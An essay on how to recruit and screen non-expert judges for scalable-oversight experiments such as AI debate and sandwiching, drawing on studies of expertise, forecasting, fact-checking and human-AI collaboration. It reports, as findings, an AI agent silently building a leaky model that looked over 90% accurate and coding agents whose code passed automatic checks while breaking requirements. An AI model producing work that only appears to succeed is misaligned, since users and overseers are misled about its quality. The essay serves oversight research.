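Doctors from different departments share most of their vocabulary, but a judge from a more distant field might not know what to ask. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how far an outsider can get by learning a field's language. From the mid-1990s, he spent long periods among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions in space. He learned to discuss their research with them but did none himself. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language without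 the ability to practise it.

*Expertise revisited I* (2016) describes a transcript of one of these conversations in which Collins breaks off and challenges readers to work out what to say next. Collins next asked the physicists which configuration the interferometer had been running in. A reader can look up what an interferometer is, but knowing that its configuration matters at that point takes much more familiarity with the field.

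Collins then tried to pass as a physicist in an "imitation game", based on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, which Collins and a second physicist answered. Nine researchers in the field tried to tell from the answers who was the real physicist. The journal *Nature* reported in 2006 that seven could not decide and the other two chose Collins.

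By then Collins had been talking to these physicists for about a decade. A chemist who reads a genetics debate for an hour lacks that preparation, although a shared scientific vocabulary helps. According to *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017), even astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community brought their existing expertise but had to learn the community's language, and so gain interactional expertise, to fit in.

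The game tested whether Collins could give convincing answers. He did not have to decide which of two physicists was right, so the result does not show that interactional expertise helps a judge tell which answer is true. It would probably help a judge question a debater. But if nine specialists cannot tell a physicist from a well-informed sociologist, a judge has little reason to trust an AI's answer just because it is fluent.

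### Explanations padded with neuroscience

People with little scientific training may be especially impressed by technical language. Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), using short explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble imagining what someone else might know. A bad one merely restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging others' knowledge. Some versions added that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which explained nothing.

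As Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) recount in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect*, Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

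Väth and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people and asked about their education. Irrelevant neuroscience again appealed mostly to people with less expertise. In their fitted model, the irrelevant neuroscience doubled the odds of a higher rating among people with only a high-school diploma and raised them by about half among those with a general university degree. It made almost no difference for people with a natural science degree and lowered the odds for neuroscience PhDs. The estimates for each level are approximate because the model assumes that the effect changes by the same amount from one level to the next.

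This suggests that scientific training outside neuroscience gives some protection. But the survey had no category for people with a PhD in an unrelated field. A historian with a doctorate would have had to choose "general university degree", and a chemist with a doctorate would have been grouped under "degree in natural sciences" with people who had only a bachelor's degree.

A classroom exercise offers more direct evidence about people from a neighbouring field. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the finding about other people's knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with neuroscience added, while the bad one averaged −0.04 and 0.07. These students were not psychologists, but adding neuroscience did not make them rate the explanations much higher. However, they rated explanations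 of only one finding, and Väth and colleagues say that the pattern became clear only after about 400 ratings.

Resisting jargon and recognising a good explanation are different skills. In the online survey, participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, on a scale from −3 to 3. Väth and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap widened with expertise. Advanced training may still help. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) describes a study of 580 people with graduate-level training in six sciences and philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that good explanations averaged 1.53 and bad ones −0.66 in that study, a much wider gap than in their own. But the two studies had different participants and designs, so training may not account for the whole difference.

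The evidence on jargon is mixed. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments in which neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople's ratings. The effect may not extend to other scientific jargon, since Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) looked for a general effect in three preregistered studies and did not find one (*The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*).

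Of these tasks, rating explanations is perhaps the closest to reading an AI's argument, because the reader has to notice when a technical sentence contributes nothing, and a debater defending a wrong answer could add many such sentences. But the participants rated how satisfying an explanation was, and a person can find an explanation satisfying without believing it. The participants also had no opposing debater to point out that the brain scans were irrelevant.

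### Historians on unfamiliar websites

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 historians with PhDs, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates examine websites and look up social and political questions. Easily faked features, such as an official-looking logo, often fooled both the historians and the students, even though historians evaluate sources for a living.

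In one task, participants compared the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the US, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many historians judged the sites by superficial features such as fonts and footnotes, and several wrongly concluded that the College was more reputable.

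The historians' professional habits may have contributed to the mistake. They can usually take footnotes in a scholarly article as a sign of care because editors and reviewers check them, but a website can publish footnotes that nobody has checked.

The fact checkers soon left an unfamiliar site and opened new tabs to find out what others said about it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. According to The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*, they also looked over their search results more carefully before clicking. When asked who had paid for a lawsuit in California, they quickly found reliable information. Some historians and students also read laterally but searched less effectively. For example, Stanford News (2017) reports that they didn't put quotation marks around exact phrases.

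The study included only ten historians and ten fact checkers, so it cannot give a precise estimate of the difference between them. The fact checkers were also specialists in the task, since checking online sources is their job. But the historians' difficulties show that people with general research skill do not always have good search habits, so a PhD who is excellent at assessing documents may still choose the wrong ones to assess.

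Search habits could make a large difference in oversight experiments where judges work alone with access to the web, as GPQA's non-experts did, but they matter much less in a debate where software has verified the quotations and the judge cannot look anything up. Comparing PhDs with laypeople on unaided web research could therefore be misleading about how well each group would judge a debate.

### Feeling like an expert

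A judge who overestimates their knowledge may accept a claim because it sounds familiar. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, measured such overestimation by asking people about things that do not exist. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes a test in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 terms, including three the researchers had made up, such as "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more likely they were to claim knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

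Warning participants that some terms were fictitious did not remove the link, so they probably were not just trying to impress the researchers. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made some people feel more knowledgeable. They were then more likely to say they had heard of places that do not exist, which suggests that feeling like an expert can lead people to make these claims.

Atir and colleagues measured how expert people felt, and a person can feel like an expert without being one. Their findings therefore don't establish the British Psychological Society's interpretation that experts are particularly vulnerable. *New article in OBHDP (September 11th, 2024)* summarises later work in which the same three psychologists propose that people who actually know more about a topic are less likely to make such claims.

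The effect was also specific to the subject. People who felt knowledgeable about biology claimed to know invented biology terms, but this did not extend in the same way to other subjects. A chemist who admits to knowing nothing about medieval law may therefore be unlikely to overclaim about it. The risk is probably greater in biochemistry, where the chemist recognises much of the vocabulary and has perhaps taken a course or two. *Learning More Than You Can Know* reports that introductory education leads people to overestimate their knowledge.

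Laypeople can be overconfident too. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the online workers expected 6.8 of their 15 forecasts to fall within 100 points of the truth, while the academics expected 5.8. The academics were about right, and the online workers' average error was 100 points larger. In Tetlock's tournaments, specialists exaggerated the chances of rare events more than dilettantes did. A doctorate in another field is therefore not a reliable sign that a judge will be overconfident, so researchers would have to measure each judge's calibration on the experiment's own questions.

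## Which personal traits predict accurate judging?

People's performance on the task, or a similar one, seems to predict their accuracy better than their education does. People who score higher on tests of numeracy, cognitive reflection and scientific reasoning also judge more accurately, but only slightly. Most of the evidence comes from people forecasting world events, reading the news or checking code, and hardly any comes from people judging a debate between AI systems.

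### How large the effects are

The broadest comparison of traits comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), including Philip Tetlock, followed 743 volunteers for two years of the tournament in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The volunteers took about two hours of tests, then answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before a certain date.

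Forecasters received a Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities they gave and what happened. Someone who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The volunteers averaged 0.30, whereas spreading the probability evenly over the possible outcomes would have scored 0.53.

The table below gives the correlation between each measure and accuracy, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts. Correlations are hard to picture, so the last column converts each one into the chance that, of two random forecasters, the one with the higher score on the measure is also the more accurate. For two normally distributed quantities with correlation *r*, that chance is

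$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Chance that the higher scorer forecasts better |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning puzzles | 0.23 | 57% |
| Political knowledge (second year's test) | 0.20 | 56% |
| Cognitive reflection (three questions) | 0.15 | 55% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 53% |
| Numeracy | 0.09 | 53% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 60% |
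| Number of forecasts made per question | 0.49 | 66% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so none of the tests helps much in choosing between two people. What the forecasters did during the tournament predicted accuracy better than any test they took beforehand. But part of the 66% comes from timing, because someone who revises a forecast the day before the deadline has more information than someone who made theirs three months earlier. When Mellers and colleagues counted only first forecasts, the effect of frequent updating disappeared, while the other associations remained.

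### Education and scientific reasoning

A survey can measure education with a single question about a person's highest qualification, but the answer is hard to interpret. Graduates differ from other people in age, income and ability, and a degree reflects what someone learned years ago, perhaps in a subject unrelated to the task. Among DellaVigna and Pope's online workers, one practice question predicted forecasting accuracy better than education did.

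Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff tried to directly measure scientific reasoning, one of the skills that education is supposed to provide. Their scale, introduced in *Development and Validation of the Scientific Reasoning Scale* (2017), has 11 short scenarios, each followed by a statement to mark true or false. In one item, reproduced in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, a researcher finds that American states with larger parks have fewer endangered species. The statement that enlarging the parks will reduce the number of endangered species is false, because the finding is only a correlation. In another item, described in *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis*, people solve a jigsaw puzzle faster in a warm, quiet room than in a cold room with a loud radio. The scientist cannot tell whether the radio slowed them down, because the cold might have.

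People with more years of education tend to score higher on this scale, but the scores also predicted things that education did not. High scorers were more likely to hold beliefs that match the scientific consensus, even after Drummond and Fischhoff controlled for education, politics, religion and two older tests of scientific literacy. They also did better on a task that required analysing scientific information.

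A later experiment allows a rough comparison of the two measures. Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does "putting on your thinking cap" reduce myside bias*, asked 605 American adults to read a short article about a study of the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare) and rate the evidence on a seven-point scale. Each additional correct answer on the reasoning scale went with a rating 0.12 points lower, or about 0.6 points lower for five more correct answers. The coefficient for education was close to zero, at 0.02. The experiment shows who scrutinises evidence but can't show who judges it correctly, because a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate.

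### Why education can matter and still predict nothing among PhDs

A correlation depends on how much people in the sample differ. If everyone in the sample has the same education, education cannot explain why some of them judge better than others, even if it matters a lot in the wider population. Statisticians call this problem range restriction.

Suppose that each additional year of education adds two percentage points to a judge's accuracy. In the general population, years of education have a standard deviation of three, so education produces differences in accuracy with a standard deviation of six points. Everything else about the judges produces differences with a standard deviation of 13.75 points. The correlation between education and accuracy is then

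$$r = \frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2 + 13.75^2}} = 0.40.$$

Now a researcher recruits only PhDs. They still differ a little, because some doctorates take longer than others, but the standard deviation is only half a year. Education now produces differences of one point, and the correlation falls to

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 13.75^2}} \approx 0.07.$$

Restricting the pool to PhDs doesn't change how much accuracy rises with each year of education. A person with six fewer years would still be 12 points less accurate on average, but the pool contains nobody like that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation between education and accuracy, a researcher would need about 47 people from the general population, or about 1,500 if all of them were PhDs.

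A pool in which everyone has a doctorate, such as the PhDs who tried the GPQA questions, cannot show whether a doctorate helps. The same applies to any trait that a study requires for entry, and in part to traits that go along with it. PhDs probably differ less in numeracy than members of the public do, so a numeracy test will look less useful among them than in an online panel.

### Numeracy

Numeracy tests measure how well people work with proportions and probabilities. One question from the Berlin Numeracy Test is how many of 50 throws of a five-sided die will show an odd number on average. Three of the five sides are odd, so the answer is 30.

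Numeracy had the weakest link with accuracy of all the traits in the table, but the forecasting tournament was a poor place to test it. Mellers and colleagues required a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds of their volunteers had some postgraduate training. The numeracy test had only three questions, which 93%, 92% and 86% of the volunteers got right. Its reliability, a measure of how well the answers to different questions agree, was 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The usual correction for an unreliable test is to divide the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which gives

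$$\frac{0.09}{\sqrt{0.11}} \approx 0.27.$$

That would put numeracy level with the reasoning puzzles. A correction this large is little better than a guess, but it shows that the original 0.09 is weak evidence about whether numeracy matters.

Perrin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, used a longer test and a task closer to judging an argument. They gave 200 students news reports of correlations, such as one between watching a lot of television and developing dementia, and asked how far each article indicated that one thing caused the other. Students who scored higher on the Scientific Reasoning Scale were clearly less likely to mistake correlation for causation (a correlation of −0.28), but those with higher numeracy scores were hardly any less likely to do so (−0.08, which could be due to chance). However, two thirds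 of the students failed one of two attention checks.

In a second study, 342 students also stated how confident they were. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 29 percentage points. Overconfidence correlated at −0.12 with numeracy and −0.28 with scientific reasoning. Perrin and colleagues conclude that numeracy helps mainly because numerate people go on to learn scientific reasoning. Their data fit that account, but they measured both skills at the same time, so they cannot tell which came first. For choosing judges, the order matters less than the fact that a test of reasoning about evidence was a better predictor than a test of reasoning about numbers.

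### Cognitive reflection

*Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* uses the best-known question on cognitive reflection as its example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

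Mellers and colleagues added a question that requires no arithmetic: if all flowers have petals and roses have petals, does it follow that roses are flowers? It does not, because the two statements allow other things to have petals too. The question is tricky because the conclusion is true, and a debate judge faces the same difficulty when a debater defends a plausible answer with a bad argument.

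The tournament volunteers averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the original questions, about the same as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the correlation of 0.15 probably understates how well the test could predict accuracy in a more ordinary group.

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk and showed each the headlines and opening sentences of 20 news articles, drawn from 207 that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles. The average ratings of 26-person crowds with above-median reflection scores agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than those of crowds with lower scores, and the same was true of political knowledge.

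Yet a crowd of only high scorers was not significantly better than a mixed one. Individual mistakes tend to cancel out in a large enough group, so removing the weaker raters gains little. Using only high scorers did, however, roughly halve the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers' level of agreement with one another.

Many oversight experiments score each judge's verdict separately, so other judges' verdicts can't offset a bad judge's mistakes. Screening should therefore help these experiments more than it helped Allen and colleagues. A researcher who plans to combine several verdicts on each question has less reason to screen and could spend the money on more judges instead.

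### Able reasoners on political questions

Reasoning ability may help less when judges care about the answer. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) asked people to interpret a set of experimental results. When the results were about a ban on carrying guns rather than a treatment for a skin rash, people were less accurate and divided along political lines. The division was wider among more numerate people. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, to reach the interpretation that suits their side.

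In Allen and colleagues' study, high scorers among both Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers more than low scorers did. Allen and colleagues read this as evidence against the view that clever people mainly use their ability to defend their politics, since high scorers in at least one party should then have agreed with the fact-checkers less. Drummond and Fischhoff's experiment on Obamacare falls in between. Participants rated evidence more highly when it supported their own view of the law. Those with high scientific reasoning scores were more critical of the evidence in general, but they showed this bias just as much as everyone else.

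The three studies may disagree partly because they gave people different tasks. Interpreting a set of numbers takes effort, and people may make that effort only when their first impression is unwelcome. Rating a headline takes half a minute and depends more on what the person already knows. Allen and colleagues also measured accuracy against the fact-checkers' opinions, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another less about political articles than about others.

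Few judges will have political loyalties about a question in organic chemistry, so this problem should not affect experiments that use science questions. But in a debate about gun control or immigration, a high numeracy score does not guarantee that a judge is impartial, and researchers would do better to recruit equal numbers of judges from each side.

### Actively open-minded thinking

Open-mindedness ought to protect against this sort of bias. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with general statements about thinking. A typical statement is that changing your mind is a sign of weakness, which an open-minded person should disagree with.

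In the tournament, scores on the open-mindedness questionnaire had a correlation of 0.10 with accuracy. Once Mellers and colleagues controlled for reasoning ability, political knowledge, training and teamwork, open-mindedness was no longer a statistically significant predictor. Range restriction may again be part of the reason, since the volunteers averaged 5.91 on a 1-to-7 scale and nobody scored below 4. Of two related measures, dislike of uncertainty had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03), and people who saw themselves as drawing on many small ideas rather than one big one were only slightly more accurate (0.09).

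A questionnaire like this is also easy to fake. Most people can tell which answer makes them look open-minded, and they have a reason to give it if the score decides whether they get paid work. The bat-and-ball question is harder to fake because people have to work out the right answer, although experienced online participants may remember it from earlier studies.

An oversight experiment can observe open-mindedness directly. If judges state a probability after every round of a debate, the researchers can check whether judges change it when the side they favor less makes a good point. That would require practice debates in which an expert has marked the good points in advance.

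### Skill at the task itself

A researcher can measure task skill by giving people a small sample of the task. In the tournament, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed. By then, people had attempted about 15 questions on average. The two groups still differed by more than half a standard deviation on the questions in the rest of the two years. People who were good at one type of question also tended to be good at others, whatever the region or the time until the deadline.

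Knowledge of the subject is another possible measure. The tournament tested political knowledge with true-or-false statements, such as one about whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute. Scores on this test predicted accuracy about as well as scores on the reasoning puzzles did.

Practice may make general ability matter less. Scores on the reasoning puzzles had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. Judges in an oversight experiment often have just a few hours of practice, so they probably resemble the forecasters at the start more than at the end.

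Selecting judges for task skill can be a problem in oversight research, though, because someone who knows a lot about the subject of a debate is no longer a non-expert. Such people are more accurate without assistance, which leaves a smaller gap for oversight to close. Researchers therefore need to separate skill at judging from knowledge of the topic, for instance by testing people on debates about other topics.

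### People checking an AI's work

Two 2026 studies come closer to testing oversight, because participants had to find mistakes in work an AI agent had done for them.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six small programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have noticed that the balance was not zero.

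Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The correlation between self-rated skill and fixing defects was 0.34, but with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.6. There were only six beginners, who fixed two defects between them.

People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at catching AI mistakes. But with 36 people, a correlation must reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

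Much of the failure came from not knowing what to test, which experience with Python would help with. Lack of effort was a smaller problem, since participants went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases. But they looked into something relevant to the task's requirements in only 40 cases and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they failed to see what the evidence meant. The task mattered even more than the person's skill, since participants fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

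Confidence did not indicate who had succeeded. After missing a defect, participants still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, and the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Dissanayake and colleagues cite similar findings from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, a 2026 study by Samuel Kaufman and others. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on the defects participants caught and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code after they found the problem.

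In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to work with an AI agent on a model that predicts which employees will leave their jobs. The data did not record who had left, so without intervention the agent invented a substitute from certain facts about each employee, then "predicted" it from the same facts. The resulting model looked over 90% accurate but had learned nothing about why people leave.

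Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the people who made them noticed it. Self-rated experts in data science made the mistake almost as often as novices (four of six experts and seven of nine novices). When Ma and colleagues asked how the finished work functioned, experts got 51% of the available points and novices 22%. The difference is large (0.86 standard deviations), but with 18 people it could be due to chance. The experts' scores were also split, with three experts scoring zero. The low-scoring experts had left nearly everything to the agent.

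Participants who were comfortable delegating to AI before they started were much more confident in their work afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. Participants also described their own habits unreliably. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the task than they had said they would be, and none was more involved. If a study asks applicants whether they check AI output carefully, many of the careless ones will probably say yes.

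Neither study tested debate or consultancy, and both relied on people's own ratings of their skill. Some oversight experiments have also asked judges about their expertise or experience in the field. These studies support field expertise as a predictor of accurate judging, but researchers cannot select for it because the judges are meant to stand in for non-experts. The studies provide almost no evidence about numeracy, reflection or open-mindedness.

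### What a study could screen for

A trial of the task is probably the best replacement for a degree requirement. Applicants would judge a few practice debates with known answers, on topics not used in the main experiment, and state their confidence in each judgment. This would measure calibration as well as accuracy, and show whether applicants take their time.

The drawback of a trial is that its results are noisy. When each debate has two possible answers, 15 practice debates measure a judge's accuracy to within about 25 percentage points either way. That would be enough to identify people who are guessing or not paying attention, but not to distinguish a judge who is right 65% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time.

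A short reasoning test could supplement the trial. The Scientific Reasoning Scale would suit debates about science because its questions are about whether evidence supports a conclusion. Adding tests of reflection, numeracy or open-minded thinking would be less useful, since scores on the scale rise with all three, according to *Formal and Informal Learning and First-Year Psychology Students' Development of Scientific Thinking*. The questions also have to be hard enough for the pool. PhDs would get nearly all simple factual questions right, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group at Yale, found that such questions mainly distinguish among people with low scores.

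Researchers should not expect much from such a test. Suppose it has a correlation of 0.2 with judging accuracy, and judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Keeping only the better half of the applicants would raise the pool's average accuracy by

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.6 \text{ points},$$

where 0.8 is how far the average of the top half of a normal distribution lies above the overall average, in standard deviations. A trial with a correlation of 0.5 would raise it by four points.

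Screening also narrows the range of the trait, which makes it harder to tell whether the trait mattered. A study could avoid this by admitting everyone who passes a basic attention check, recording their test scores, and comparing high and low scorers afterwards. It would need about 200 judges, ten times as many as Ma and colleagues tested, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

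## How can a judge's own knowledge make a protocol look better than it is?

A judge can answer the questions where they already know the answer and accept the model's answer to all the others. This shortcut is more accurate than either the judge or the model alone, even if the judge never catches a mistake by examining what the model says. Its advantage over the model shrinks as models improve, because a better model leaves fewer errors for the judge to correct. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues suggest that the shortcut explains part of an influential early success for scalable oversight. When they tested people on questions that few could answer unaided, people working with a model did no better than the model alone.

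### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a company that supplies workers to label data for AI developers. Five of them worked on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions taken largely from practice exams in subjects such as law, sociology and mathematics. The other five had five minutes per question on QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Everyone answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and then a different 100 without it.

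The published results exclude one participant from each task. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, well above the model's scores. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but thought that these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Excluding them made sense for a sandwiching experiment, but it also made the protocol look slightly better, because the unaided average on MMLU would have been about 63% rather than 57% with the excluded participant.

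| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the "best prompt", the model reasoned step by step 20 times, and software picked the most promising attempt. People using the model still scored about ten points higher on both tasks. Going by rough estimates of expert performance, they recovered 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU estimate, 90%, is a guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the QuALITY estimate, 93.5%, comes from people who read the stories without a time limit.

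Access to the model also made people more confident. On QuALITY, their average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, which was close to their accuracy. On MMLU, it rose from 54% to 80%, so people who had been slightly underconfident became overconfident. When the group's combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

### Answering what they knew

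Participants described questioning the model carefully. One MMLU question was about the legal term for a rule that requires building plots to be at least two acres. The participant asked the model to define each of the four options, reset the conversation to clear its earlier replies, and only then asked the whole question. Others asked about each option separately and looked for contradictions. If this kind of questioning made people accurate, one might expect longer conversations to end in better answers.

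Recchia and colleagues found the opposite when they analysed the MMLU transcripts. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The difference was larger in a replication Bowman's team had run with a stronger model, at 3.6 messages against 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered from their own knowledge when they could and deferred to the model when they couldn't.

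The transcripts fit this explanation but don't establish it. People probably ask more about hard questions, and they would get more of those wrong even if asking helped. An average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer also suggests that participants often did more than ask once and agree. To settle this, researchers would need to record what each person believed before the conversation.

The shortcut could not work on QuALITY, because participants did not already know the obscure short stories it uses. They could skim the text for an answer themselves, but that left less time to question the model. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on this task, where conversations averaged 4.5 messages for both right and wrong answers. The time limit may have helped hide a link by preventing long conversations about hard questions.

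Yet people beat the model with the simple prompt by about 18 points on both QuALITY and MMLU. On QuALITY, they did this by asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then searching the story to check that the quotation was real. The QuALITY result is better evidence that people can supervise a model through conversation than the MMLU result is. But these participants were blinded judges, so the result may not carry over to laypeople facing technical evidence that they cannot check.

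### What the shortcut is worth

Suppose a judge knows a share *k* of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right a share *m* of the time. The judge scores

$$k + (1-k)m,$$

which is higher than the model's own score by

$$k + (1-k)m - m = k(1-m).$$

This gain is the share of questions that the judge can answer and the model gets wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, a judge who knows 10% of the answers gains 3 points over the model, and one who knows 40% gains 12. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same judges gain 0.5 points and 2 points.

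This decline would not show up in a study that compares assisted judges only with unassisted ones. The judge who knows 40% of the answers scores 55% alone, by guessing among four options on the rest. The same judge scores 82% with the weaker model and 97% with the stronger one. The benefit of assistance therefore appears to grow from 27 points to 42, while the judge's own contribution falls from 12 points to 2.

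The formula assumes that the model is just as accurate on questions the judge knows as on the others. But people and models probably find many of the same questions easy. If the model is right 70% of the time overall but 90% of the time on the questions the judge knows, a judge who knows 40% of the answers gains four points instead of 12. The gain could also be larger than the formula predicts if judges happen to know the things the model doesn't.

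It also assumes that judges can tell what they know. Suppose a judge feels sure about 40% of the questions but is right on only 80% of those. Overruling the model on those questions would raise overall accuracy by four points if the model scores 70%, but lower it by six points if the model scores 95%. As models improve, a judge needs to be more certain before overruling one.

The formula matches the MMLU result almost exactly. If Bowman's participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options, their unaided score of 57.2% implies that they knew about 43% of the answers:

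$$k = \frac{0.572 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.43.$$

Deferring on the rest to a model that scores 57.2% would give 75.6%, and participants scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck. If the model was as accurate in conversation as it was with the best prompt, deferring would have given about 80%, which is more than participants scored. Still, participants knew enough that their own knowledge could explain the whole gain, even after Bowman and colleagues removed the person who knew the most.

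The same calculation makes little sense for QuALITY, because it assumes that participants could use their five minutes twice, once to skim the story and once to talk to the model. It gives 72% with the simple prompt and 77% with the best one, while participants achieved 76.8%.

### What happens with a stronger model

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used MMLU questions to compare people working with a strong model to people working with a weak one. It randomly assigned 650 people recruited through Prolific to talk to either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The "together" columns below cover participants who tried each question before asking the model. The "model" columns give the model's accuracy when it received the full question and could answer at any length.

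| Subject | People alone | Together | GPT-4o | People alone | Together | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 90% | 99% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 73% | 85% | 45% | 64% | 64% |
| College maths | 28% | 52% | 73% | 40% | 48% | 41% |
| Physics | 55% | 84% | 97% | 46% | 73% | 62% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 78% | 72% | 79% | 74% | 49% |

People matched or beat Llama in every subject, but only their lead on moral scenarios was statistically significant. With GPT-4o, they did much better in mathematics and physics than they had alone, but still scored 9 to 21 points below the model. The formula predicts that a judge's advantage will shrink as the model improves, but not that the judge will fall behind.

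They fell behind mainly because they often didn't get the model's best answer. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the participant the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Many participants had left out necessary information or asked a slightly different question, and the software stopped them from copying and pasting the original. In the formula, *m* should therefore be the accuracy of the answers that judges actually get, which may be well below the model's benchmark score.

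Whether assisted participants appear to outperform the model also depends on how researchers test the model alone. GPT-4o scored 49% on high-school mathematics when it saw a few examples and had to reply with a single letter, but 85% when it could write freely. The assisted participants scored 73%, which is 24 points above the first score and 12 points below the second.

This also affects the strongest argument that people do more than defer. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data and found that people improved on their unaided performance even on questions the model could not solve alone. They put GPT-4o's own accuracy at 71%, its average on the ChatBench questions when it replied with a single letter. When it could write freely, it averaged about 87%. If Riedl and Weidmann used the single-letter scores to decide which questions the model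 could not solve, then it could solve some of those questions in an ordinary conversation.

Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which participants correctly answered questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong, even when it could write freely. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in 49% of these conversations, which suggests that the way participants asked had helped. In the rest, participants reached the correct answer without GPT-4o giving it, through knowledge, reasoning or luck.

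Being able to ask questions may matter here. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 1,621 people in an earlier experiment, some of whom received an AI system's advice and explanations but could not reply to it. On every item where the advice was wrong, people who received it did worse than people working alone. But the tasks differed from those in ChatBench, so conversation may not be the only reason for the contrast.

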